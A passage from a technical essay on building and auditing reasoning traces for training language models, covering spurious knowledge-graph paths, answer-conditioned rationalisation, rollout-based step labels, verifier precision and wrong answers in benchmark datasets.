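The penalty can also fall on a correct path. In the question about the Colorado River and the Mountain Time Zone, the river path leads to the three recorded answers and to Utah. If it retrieves nothing else, its impurity is 1/4, although it is half of the right evidence. Paths that cover only one condition of a longer question usually have this problem, because the other condition removes the wrong entities.

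### What many questions reveal together

Suppose a dataset has 100 questions of the form "In which country did this person die?" The place-of-death path gives the right answer for all 100 people, and the citizenship path gives the right answer for the 90 who died in the country where they were citizens. The wording and the relations hardly vary, so the score the scorer gives each path is nearly the same on every question.

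An ordinary classifier gives the citizenship path a score of about 0.9, because the path is labelled correct 90 times and wrong 10 times. The bag objective drives that score towards zero. For the 90 people who died in their country of citizenship, a high score for the place-of-death path is enough to satisfy the bag, so nothing pushes the citizenship path's score up. For the other 10, the citizenship path retrieves only a wrong country, so the penalty pushes its score down. These 10 exceptions are enough to identify the path as spurious for all 100 questions, including the 90 where both paths reach the answer.

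This only works if the scorer can see the question, because citizenship is the right path for other questions. When Gao and colleagues hid the question from the scorer, the final system performed much worse. On the question about the Khorshid newspaper, the full scorer's preference shifted gradually towards the annotated path through the circulation area during training.

Gaps in the graph can reverse the effect. Suppose the place of death is missing for 20 of the 100 people, and 18 of those 20 died in their country of citizenship. For these 18, the citizenship path is the only one in the bag, so the bag objective demands a high score for it. The two exiles among the 20 have no path to the answer, so Gao and colleagues' procedure drops their questions. Eight exiles remain, and with two candidate paths per question the penalty for each has a weight of 1/2. If c is the citizenship path's score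 between 0 and 1, the part of the loss that still depends on it is

−18 · log c − 4 · log(1 − c)

This is smallest at c = 18/22, or about 0.82. In practice, Gao and colleagues add up to 50 sampled paths to each WebQSP question and 200 to each CWQ question, which weakens the penalty on any one path and would push c closer to 1. The scorer would still rank the place-of-death path higher wherever the graph contains it. Where the graph lacks that path, the scorer would accept citizenship as the trace. If the data contained no exiles, the scorer could not learn the difference from answers and would have to rely on the meaning of the relation names.

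Such an error matters mainly because it repeats. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the effect of repetition in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They took a model's sampled solutions, labelled right or wrong, and flipped some of the labels, either at random or by a rule that flipped the labels of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated the cosine between the average update from the altered labels and the average update from the true labels. A cosine of 1 means both updates push the model in the same direction, and a negative value means they push it in partly opposite directions.

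| Labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 are estimation error. Random errors push the model in different directions for different questions and cancel out over a large batch. On average they only shorten the update, because flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. Errors that follow a rule all push the model in the same direction, so a larger batch doesn't cancel them out.

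Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors behaved like random ones in their short training runs. By contrast, in the collapse onto the answer "1", almost every question got the same wrong label. Their experiments did not involve knowledge-graph paths, but giving citizenship in place of the country of death is clearly a systematic error. A scorer or verifier that is wrong about 10% of paths could do little damage if its mistakes are scattered, but much more if they all concern the same relation.

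## Reasoning that can only be sampled: mathematics and free text

A graph search with a hop limit can list every path, but a language model could write far too many solutions to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a passage of just 20 tokens can take 10^100 forms, and a solution to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the board game Go, where a program chooses among a few hundred moves at most. They have the model write a fixed number of continuations and treat those as the available moves.

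Researchers sample k whole solutions to a problem, compare each final answer with the recorded one, and keep the solutions that match. This filter removes only solutions with wrong answers, so if the model tends to reach right answers through spurious reasoning, that reasoning will also be common among the kept traces.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

If each attempt reaches the right answer with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

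coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares an easy problem with a hard one.

| Attempts k | Easy problem, p = 0.5 | Hard problem, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% |

Suppose a dataset has 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and we sample ten solutions to each. We get a trace for nearly all the easy problems but only about 91 of the hard ones, so 85% of the problems with a trace are easy. If we keep every correct solution instead of one per problem, we get about 2,500 traces for easy problems and 100 for hard ones, so 96% of the traces are for easy problems.

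*Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) samples up to ten solutions to each problem and removes the problem from the training set if none is right. It then samples up to ten continuations from each step of the successful solution, looking for one that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't. If it can't find both, it removes the problem. This also removes very easy problems, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time from some step will get all ten continuations right 60% of the time.

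More attempts would recover more of the hard problems, but the extra traces may be worse. Suppose 1% of attempts on either kind of problem reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These attempts make up only 2% of the successful solutions on the easy problem, where half of all attempts succeed, but 50% on the hard problem. With one trace per problem, raising k from 10 to 100 in the example above increases the share of flawed traces from about 9% to about 24%, because most of the added traces belong to hard problems.

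### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

Chia and colleagues think a model is unlikely to reach the right answer through faulty steps. Later measurements suggest that this depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked solutions to 146 olympiad-type problems. The answers were right for 117 of them, but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) had sound reasoning. In one group of problems, all 13 right answers came from unsound solutions.

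With 117 solutions, sampling error is about nine percentage points either way. The figure also depends on the definition of unsound, which here includes incomplete reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is similarly strict. It instructs a language model that audits solutions to treat both random guessing and skipped intermediate steps as flaws, even when the final answer is right. A solution that skips a step may still be a usable trace, but a lucky guess is not.

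Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check solutions with right answers, all written by a small Qwen mathematics model. Flawed steps became more common as the problems got harder, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (Omni-MATH). Chia and colleagues' assumption may therefore hold for the grade-school problems in their training data but not for the competition problems. These models are now old, and stronger ones should solve more olympiad problems soundly. But a match with the recorded answer is still weakest as evidence of sound reasoning when a problem is at the edge of a model's ability.

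### Showing the answer to the writer

On a problem with p = 0.02, a model needs 50 attempts on average to produce one trace that reaches the right answer. Showing it the answer and asking for the reasoning usually takes fewer attempts. *STaR* (2022) made this approach popular. A model first tries to solve each problem. It then receives the right answer to each problem it failed and writes a justification, a step *STaR* calls rationalisation. Developers fine-tune the model on both kinds of solution and repeat the process.

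The paper warns that the method collects many poor rationales where guessing often succeeds, as in yes/no questions, and describes filtering them out as an open problem. Spurious programs were so common in the true-or-false picture dataset for the same reason.

Several recent methods still reveal the answer:

- Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, reveal it only when none of a question's sampled solutions is right. A second model then merges the successful solutions into a short trace that keeps the steps they share.
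- Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, reveal it for every question. They sample several traces, discard badly formatted ones, and keep the trace that makes the recorded answer most probable.
- Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, give GPT-4o a factual claim, the evidence and the correct verdict, and ask it to explain the verdict.

Cho and colleagues assume that correct solutions share the same essential steps and that each incorrect solution misses or contradicts at least one of them. Like voting among programs, their method fails when most successful solutions share a flaw, because the merged trace keeps the flaw as an essential step. The risk is greatest when every candidate comes from a prompt that contained the answer.

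Zhong and colleagues' filter has a more basic problem. They recognise that traces written from the answer can be flawed or trivial, but they score a trace by how well it predicts the answer, which favours traces that simply state it. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 given a trace that derives it step by step, and 0.99 given a trace that states it in the first line, the filter keeps the second trace.

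Zheng and Lee kept only the explanations that ended in the right verdict. This reduced 55,489 examples to 50,011, so about one in ten failed even though GPT-4o had been told what to conclude. They later had the model they were training argue for every possible verdict on each claim, and trained it to prefer the argument for the true one. They observed that arguments for wrong verdicts tended to be forced and inconsistent. This contrast could also help evaluate traces, because a model's argument for the right verdict is weak evidence if it can argue for a wrong one just as convincingly.

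### "My reasoning must lead to Sudan"

A model that already has the answer can argue backwards from it. For example, if asked why Costa died in Portugal, it could cite his citizenship in a fluent paragraph that never mentions Figueira da Foz.

Yan and colleagues created the demonstrations for their knowledge-graph model this way. The main text of their paper describes the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a question and a graph. The prompt in the appendix also includes the correct answer and requires Gemini's final answer to match it. They then filtered the results for correct structure and facts, which left 3,537 demonstrations for CWQ.

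The appendix also contains a full trace for the question about a country with ISO number 736 that imports from Japan. The graph lacks the ISO number, so the model turns to "the given answer", Sudan, and looks for a path to it. After finding a path through one of the unnamed trade records, the model infers that Sudan must have the ISO number because Sudan is the correct answer, and adds, "My reasoning must lead to Sudan."

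Yan and colleagues attribute this trace to their own trained model, not to Gemini. The prompt they publish for that model has no field for the answer, but it repeats the instruction to match "the provided correct answer". The model may have produced Sudan's code from its training and copied the backward style from its demonstrations, or the answer may have been in its input. They don't discuss these possibilities, and they present the case as a success at handling missing facts.

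The trace would pass most automatic checks, since its final answer is right and the triples it cites are in the graph. But the same argument, including the inference about the ISO number, would have worked equally well if the given answer had been "Tanzania". The rival system's output for the same question, which Yan and colleagues show, includes a path from Japan through another trade record to Tanzania.

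### Measuring the leak

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) isolates the effect of revealing the answer. Qwen3-8B solved the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and the other adding the answer and asking for reasoning that arrives at it. The comparison uses the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a solution with the right answer, so an answer check could not distinguish the two sets of solutions.

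| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Median point at which the answer first appears | 59% of the way through | 30% of the way through |
| Traces that contain the answer in the first 5% | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Median length in characters | 24,700 | 18,200 |

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the model scored 95.1% after training on the traces written without the answer, almost the same as before. After training on the other set, it scored 78.9%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Traces written without the answer still gave 95.0% on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues cut them to the length of the others, so length does not explain the gap.

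Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive the solution first reduced the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two more neutral instructions reduced it to about one point. Another experiment used only traces that mention the answer early. Deleting the line where the answer first appears, about 1.4% of a typical trace, raised the trained model's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. Revealing the answer caused no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, perhaps because those tests require little derivation.

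Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's compromise of revealing the answer only for problems the model had failed. This scored 4.0 points lower than using only the traces written without the answer. In this test, leaving out the failed problems worked better than rationalisation, which is meant to fill the gap that sampling leaves among hard problems.

That doesn't contradict the gains reported in the STaR paper, which used much weaker models. One model in Lee and colleagues' experiments scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before training, 82.4% after training on answer-revealed traces, and 89.7% after training on traces written without the answer instead. A developer who compared only the first two scores would conclude that revealing the answer had helped.

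### Hiding the answer can make the leak worse

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to mention the answer until the end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on 10,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Each "answer" was a complete written response. They measured the leak in three ways:

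- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the trace, excluding words from the question.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace when it can see the response.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much easier the response is to predict after reading the trace.

In symbols, with H for entropy, trajectory anchoring is the average over the trace's tokens of

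H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far)

If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If adding the answer makes one of them almost certain, the entropy falls to nearly 0, so this token contributes about 2 bits.

Telling the model to hide the answer reduced how many of the response's words appeared in the trace (lexical anchoring) but increased the response's influence on how the model wrote the trace (trajectory anchoring). Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, and they compare this to how hard people find it not to think about something. The measurements show only that the dependence is stronger, not why.

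Probabilistic anchoring is close to the score that Zhong and colleagues use to select traces, but Peng and colleagues treat a very high value as a warning sign. Neither reading is safe on its own, because a trace can make the answer easy to predict either by proving it or by merely containing it.

Peng and colleagues instead have the model write an outline first. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, retrieval or backtracking, and a short description without specific values ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). The model then expands the outline into a full trace. This reduced all three kinds of anchoring, although the model can still see the answer at both stages. Training on traces from a refined version of this method gave scores up to 10 points higher than training on traces written with an instruction to hide the answer.

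### Scoring a step by what follows it

All these methods accept or reject a whole solution. To label individual steps, researchers can have a model continue from each step many times and count how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach the recorded answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this the standard way to avoid human labels when training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates it in two ways. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the answer, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

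Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and 20 of the pens are faulty, so 72 − 20 = 52 pens work. A solution begins with the wrong step "12 boxes of 6 pens make 62 pens", and we sample eight rollouts from there. Three continue with 62 and reach 42. The other five correct the multiplication to 72 and reach 52. The wrong step gets a soft label of 5/8 and a hard label of 1. A correct first step on an olympiad problem might lead to the answer in only one rollout out of eight, so its soft label would be 1/8.

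The coverage formula applies here too. If a share r of continuations reach the answer, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where N is the number of rollouts.

| Share r that reach the answer | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | almost 100% |

A row can describe either a correct step on a hard problem or a wrong step from which the model sometimes recovers. More rollouts make the label more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Better models can make the second case more common. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes training that starts solutions with deliberate errors in calculation or logic and encourages the model to recover from them. This skill is useful for solving problems,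 but it makes rollouts from a wrong step more likely to succeed.

An extreme case is a solution that reaches the right answer despite a flawed step. If that solution counts as one of the rollouts, every step in it gets a hard label of 1, including the flawed one, because each step can lead to the right answer.

### Finding the first error by halving

Sampling eight rollouts from every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 rollouts. OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, needs fewer because it looks only for the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It samples rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the remaining steps, so a 16-step solution takes about four rounds of eight rollouts, or 32 in total.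 OmegaPRM also saves and reuses earlier rollouts. Luo and colleagues used it to collect more than 1.5 million step labels.

The search assumes that no rollout can succeed after an error. Suppose the first error is in step 3, and the model recovers from it in 10% of rollouts. With eight rollouts from step 8, there is a 57% chance that at least one reaches the answer. The search then labels the first eight steps as correct and looks for the error among steps 9 to 16. One recovery therefore produces two wrong labels, because the search marks a flawed step as correct and a later step as the first error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that any successful rollout should count "regardless of false positives".

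### Rollouts against judges and people

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much these errors matter. They labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They trained one process reward model on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K.

The three models were evaluated on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a model can't do well by accepting every solution.

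| Source of labels | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (hardest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollouts gave the best results on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems, as the formula predicts. On an easy problem, eight failures in a row are strong evidence that a step is wrong, but on a hard one they may only show that the problem is hard. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on rollout labels recognised 54.4% of the flawless solutions as flawless and found 12.1% of the errors, compared with 95.4% and 22.3% for the model trained on the judge's labels.

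The rollout and judge labels cover the same solutions, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing either with the human labels. The human labels cover a different, smaller set drawn only from MATH, which makes their advantage on the olympiad problems more striking. These scores measure the trained models, not the labels, so they don't show what share of the labels were wrong.

A more common test gave the opposite ranking. In best-of-8 selection, a process reward model chooses one of eight solutions to a problem, and its choice is scored only on the final answer. Rollout labels averaged 65.9, the judge's labels 65.3 and human labels 64.9. All three did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer, which is useful for choosing an answer but is different from whether the current step is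 correct. The test also rewards a model for accepting flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful rollout out of eight before counting a step as correct. Performance fell on both tests as they raised the threshold. A higher threshold rejects more of the wrong steps that the model recovers from, but it also rejects correct steps on hard problems.

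### Keeping only the labels that agree

Since rollouts and judges make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A model trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels also worked much better than soft ones after filtering. There was little difference before filtering, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise.

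Keeping only the labels on which both methods agree reduces errors. Suppose each method gives a label of right or wrong, rollouts err 30% of the time and the judge errs 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both labels are correct in 56% of cases and both are incorrect in 6%. The filter keeps these 62%, and only about one in ten of the kept labels is incorrect. If the mistakes overlap, so that both labels are incorrect in 10% of cases, one in seven of the kept labels is incorrect.

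This may explain why agreement worked better here than in Zou and colleagues' experiment with knowledge graphs, where it brought no clear benefit. They combined two language models that read the same text and so probably made many of the same mistakes. A rollout provides a different kind of evidence because it tests where a step leads.

*Athena* (2025) instead requires agreement between rollouts from a weak model and rollouts from a strong one. If only the strong model reaches the answer, the step may be correct but difficult, or it may be an error that only the strong model can recover from. The filter discards both cases. However, it still accepts a wrong step as correct if both models can recover from it, as they probably could in the pens example.

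The judge is also a weak point. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that the leading models of the time had difficulty locating the first error in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution. Models have improved quickly at this task, though. When Zhang and colleagues used general language models directly as judges on ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on average and OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Rollouts may add little to a judge that good.

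ProcessBench also includes 521 solutions with right answers but flawed steps, which an answer check always misses. Zhang and colleagues compared three process reward models built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. The one trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 19 of the 521 solutions, the one trained on human labels in 174, and the one trained on labels that had passed the agreement filter in 290. Agreement filtering helped most where rollouts alone are weakest, but the resulting model still missed 44% of these errors.

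## How often constructed traces are wrong

Yan and colleagues trained a model on constructed traces without reporting how many of them were wrong. A single percentage would not have been enough, because a verifier can avoid most mistakes by accepting almost nothing. Describing a set of labels takes three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of accepted paths that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of all correct paths that the procedure accepts, where the total includes paths that the search missed.
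- The *empty share* is the share of questions with no accepted path.

For the question "Which countries border Spain?", Zou and colleagues describe a path that links Spain to Portugal through their shared currency, the euro. Accepting this path lowers precision, while missing or rejecting the path through their shared border lowers recall.

Precision also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a verifier accepts one path for the first question, and that path is correct, but accepts nine paths for the second question, of which only one is correct. Averaging the precision of the two questions gives 56%, while pooling all ten paths gives 20%. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a developer who trains on every accepted path.

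### Many candidates, one correct path

Suppose each question has n candidate paths and exactly one is correct. The verifier accepts a correct path with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. On average it accepts t correct paths and (n − 1)·f wrong ones per question, so over many questions

precision = t / (t + (n − 1)·f)

If one of 20 candidate paths is correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct paths and 10% of wrong ones accepts an average of 0.9 correct paths and 1.9 wrong ones per question. Only 32% of the paths it accepts are correct, even though it judges 90% of all paths correctly. If it accepted just 1% of wrong paths, precision would be 83%. The table keeps t at 90%, and the number of candidates in its last row is close to the average that Zou and colleagues counted on GrailQA before merging.

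| Candidates per question | 10% of wrong paths accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 275 | 3% | 25% | 77% |

Accepting more of the correct paths barely improves precision. With 20 candidates and a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong paths, accepting every correct path would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. To reach 95% precision, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 400 wrong paths.

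If mistakes on different paths are independent, we can also work out what happens to each question. These figures are for 20 candidates.

| Paths accepted for a question | 10% of wrong paths accepted | 1% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct path | 12% | 74% |
| The correct path and at least one wrong path | 78% | 16% |
| Only wrong paths | 9% | 2% |
| None | 1% | 8% |

Both verifiers reject the correct path for 10% of the questions. For those questions, the lenient verifier usually accepts a wrong path, while the strict one usually accepts none. The strict verifier therefore leaves many questions unlabeled that the lenient one would label wrongly, so precision means little without the share of questions that have no accepted path.

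Keeping only the top-ranked path limits wrong labels to one per question. Precision is then the share of questions for which the correct path ranks first. For GPT-4o on CWQ, it was 56.5%, measured against the reference paths.

### How errors combine

A question gets a correct trace only if a correct path leads to the recorded answer, the search finds that path, and the verifier accepts it. If each of these happens 90% of the time, independently, 73% of questions get a correct trace. Without independence, the share could range from 70%, if no question fails in more than one way, to 90%, if the same questions fail in all three ways.

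The errors are unlikely to be independent, because long questions are harder both to search and to judge. Suppose half the questions are short and half are long. The search finds the correct path for 99% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, and the verifier accepts it in 95% and 60% of those cases, respectively. Multiplying the average rates suggests that 58% of questions get a correct trace, slightly below the true 62%. More importantly, the product hides the gap between the short questions, 94% of which get a correct trace, and the long ones, only 30% of which do.

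Dependence can also increase errors. When the correct path is not among the candidates, every path that the verifier accepts is wrong. Given 20 wrong paths per question, the lenient verifier above would accept at least one for 88% of these questions, and the strict one for 18%. A verifier that looks for the best available path would accept a wrong one almost every time.

### Wrong answers in the dataset

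All these methods assume that the recorded answer is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who are not the Qwen team's Zhang and colleagues, checked this assumption by hand in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. They used more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets. Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and suitable, and whether the SPARQL query, if there was one, was faithful.

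The table includes the two main datasets for constructed traces, as well as GrailQA and KGQAGen-10k. Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k themselves. The 95% intervals reflect only the sample sizes.

| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 of 1,639 | 52% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | 300 of 3,531 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| GrailQA | 60 of 13,231 | 30% | 20–43% |
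| KGQAGen-10k | 300 of 10,787 | 96.3% | 94–98% |

The percentages combine several kinds of fault that affect traces differently, so it doesn't follow that half of all traces built from WebQSP are wrong.

A recorded answer that doesn't fit the question does the most damage. In QALD-9-Plus, which extends a dataset of expert-written questions, the recorded answer to "Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to?" is Chelsea Clinton. The correct path goes from Bill Clinton to his daughter and then to her husband, Marc Mezvinsky. A search for paths to the recorded answer would discard that path and could keep the one-step path from father to daughter, which a verifier might accept because it matches half of the question. WebQSP gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but that was the year of his debut, so any path to it answers a different question.

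An outdated answer often doesn't make the path wrong. WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. The last version of Freebase predates his departure, so a path through the presidency can still lead to him. The relations in that path are correct, although a model that memorizes the triples will learn an outdated fact.

Incomplete answers cause problems for some methods but not others. One question asks for the heraldic supporters in the British coat of arms, and the recorded answer lists only the lion, not the unicorn. A search would still find the right path to the lion. But if the graph records both animals, a method that penalizes paths for returning unlisted entities, such as Gao and colleagues' scorer, would penalize the right path for also returning the unicorn.

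An ambiguous question may have no single correct trace. For example, "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could be about any of several athletes or a character in *The Great Gatsby*. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to have counted as a fault, since 98.7% of the FreeBaseQA sample passed even though Zhang and colleagues consider many of the dataset's questions trivial.

GrailQA's measured error rate depends heavily on the standard used. Only 30% of its sampled questions passed, whereas Gu and colleagues had found a mismatch between question and query in three of the 100 they checked. One question that failed asks which fossil specimen dates from the Eocene, and its only recorded answer is *Darwinius masillae*. Many other fossils qualify, but if Freebase linked only this one to the Eocene, the question, path and answer agree within the graph. That agreement matters more for building traces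 than whether the answer is complete in the real world.

KGQAGen-10k's high score also has limits. A language model wrote each question along with an answer and a query. If the query didn't return that answer, another model revised it until it did, up to three times. This process again searches for any query that reaches a given answer, so it can produce spurious queries. Cattaneo and colleagues also found that 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answer. Such questions can be useless for teaching a model to reason, even if their answers are correct.

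### What "unverifiable" means

Some datasets come with text passages instead of a graph. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checked whether the evidence passages in three of these datasets support the recorded answers. A language model extracted triples from the passages, ran up to two more passes to find triples it had missed, and merged different names for the same entity. The procedure then looked for a connected path to the answer and marked the question as unverifiable if it found none.

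| Dataset | Training questions marked unverifiable | Validation questions marked unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| MuSiQue | 10.8% | 14.2% |

Some of these questions are faulty. One asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as Palestinian, but the recorded answer is Lebanon. Another asks where a film's composer died, though the passages give only the year. A third confuses the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder with his grandson of the same name.

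The procedure wrongly marked other questions that are sound. For one of them, the passages give a complete path to the recorded answer: Beena Sarwar edits a peace initiative, the Jang group sponsors it, and the group's newspaper is based in Karachi. Kwon and colleagues don't report how often such mistakes occur.

The figures could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of faulty questions. They include some sound questions, and they can miss faulty ones whose passages contain a spurious path to the answer. Even when the procedure found a path, it may not have found the right one.

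### The questions that disappear

A question with no accepted path usually drops out of the training data. This helps when the dataset's answer is wrong, since a wrong answer may have no plausible path leading to it. But the procedure also drops sound questions, mostly those that need more hops than the search allows, involve counting or comparing, require several paths together, or concern entities with few recorded facts.

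Some losses occur before the search starts, because many researchers search only a small graph that others have extracted from Freebase for each question. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that the widely used graphs for CWQ cover only two hops around the question's entities, although some questions need up to four.

Because of this selection, the remaining data make the procedure look better than it is. Suppose a team has 700 short questions and 300 long ones, and keeps at most one trace for each.

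| | Short questions | Long questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Questions with a trace | 660 | 120 | 780 |
| Questions with a correct trace | 594 | 60 | 654 |

The team could truthfully report that 84% of its traces are correct. But only 65% of its questions have a correct trace, and the share of long questions has fallen from 30% to 15%.

If the team also tests its model only on questions with a trace, the score rises for the same reason. A model that correctly answers 85% of short questions and 45% of long ones would score 73% on the full set and 79% on the questions with a trace.

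Kwon and colleagues tested their system only on questions that had passed their check. They argue that the check doesn't simply remove hard questions, and they give three ordinary questions that it wrongly marked as unverifiable, but three chosen examples can't establish this. MuSiQue has the longest reasoning chains of the three datasets and lost the largest share of its questions. This could mean that the check removes harder questions, though MuSiQue may also contain the most faulty ones. The system averaged 75.6% on the MuSiQue questions that remained. If it could answer only 40% of the removed ones, its score on the whole set would be about 71%.

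Selection can also make a test harder. *HiddenPathQA* kept 1,055 of 7,615 candidate questions, and the rejected ones included questions whose wording gave away the relations in the path. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on typical questions.

### An audit that a team could run

Most of these errors can be measured at modest cost. A team that builds traces could take four steps:

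1. Run the whole procedure on questions with annotated queries, without showing it the queries, and compare its traces with the reference paths.
2. Have two people label a sample from the team's own data, including rejected paths and dropped questions.
3. Run the procedure on a dataset whose traces are known by construction.
4. Report precision, recall and the empty share for each number of hops, with confidence intervals.

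Reference paths let researchers distinguish search errors, where the reference path is not among the candidates, from verification errors, where it is among them but the verifier rejects it.

The comparison should use relation paths or every instance of the query, not just one stored example. A GTSQA question asks who directed an Italian film, originally in French, based on *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. The stored trace runs through one film to Fernando Cerchio, but the query also returns a second film, by Henri Decoin. A trace through the second film is equally correct but would fail an exact comparison with the stored one. Cattaneo and colleagues report that 28.4% of training questions and 15.5% of test questions have fewer stored triples than the query returns.

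Even the full query misses alternatives that use other relations, such as Nieuw-Weerdinge's direct link to the Netherlands, so people need to read a sample of the traces that disagree with the reference. If 30% of traces disagree and a fifth of those are valid alternatives, the error rate is 24%.

The annotated queries may also be wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a related field, in which systems translate questions into SQL, the standard query language for tables. An AI agent tested each annotated query on the database and flagged suspected errors. Experts then checked every flag and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the annotator had swapped longitude and latitude.

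An earlier expert audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had put the error rate at 32.3%, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditors check and what they count as an error. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions. Such errors can change which method looks best. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 examples and retested 16 systems, one rose from seventh place to first. Comparisons between verifiers could be just as unreliable if the reference paths contain similar errors. These rates come from SQL datasets, so we can't infer from them how many of WebQSP's or CWQ's queries are wrong.

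Hand labelling avoids dependence on old queries. Cattaneo and colleagues' audit of 150 GTSQA questions is a useful model. They drew five questions from each of 14 reasoning structures and another 80 at random. Both annotators judged that 138 questions (92%) at least mostly matched their queries, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 86.5% to 95.4%. Both saw a full match for 73% of the questions, with an interval of 66% to 80%. The choice of standard therefore affects the result more than sampling error does here.

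These intervals are calculated as if the 150 questions were a simple random sample, although the audit deliberately oversampled rare structures. To estimate the rate for a whole dataset, a team has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of the dataset. In this invented example, people check 50 traces from each group.

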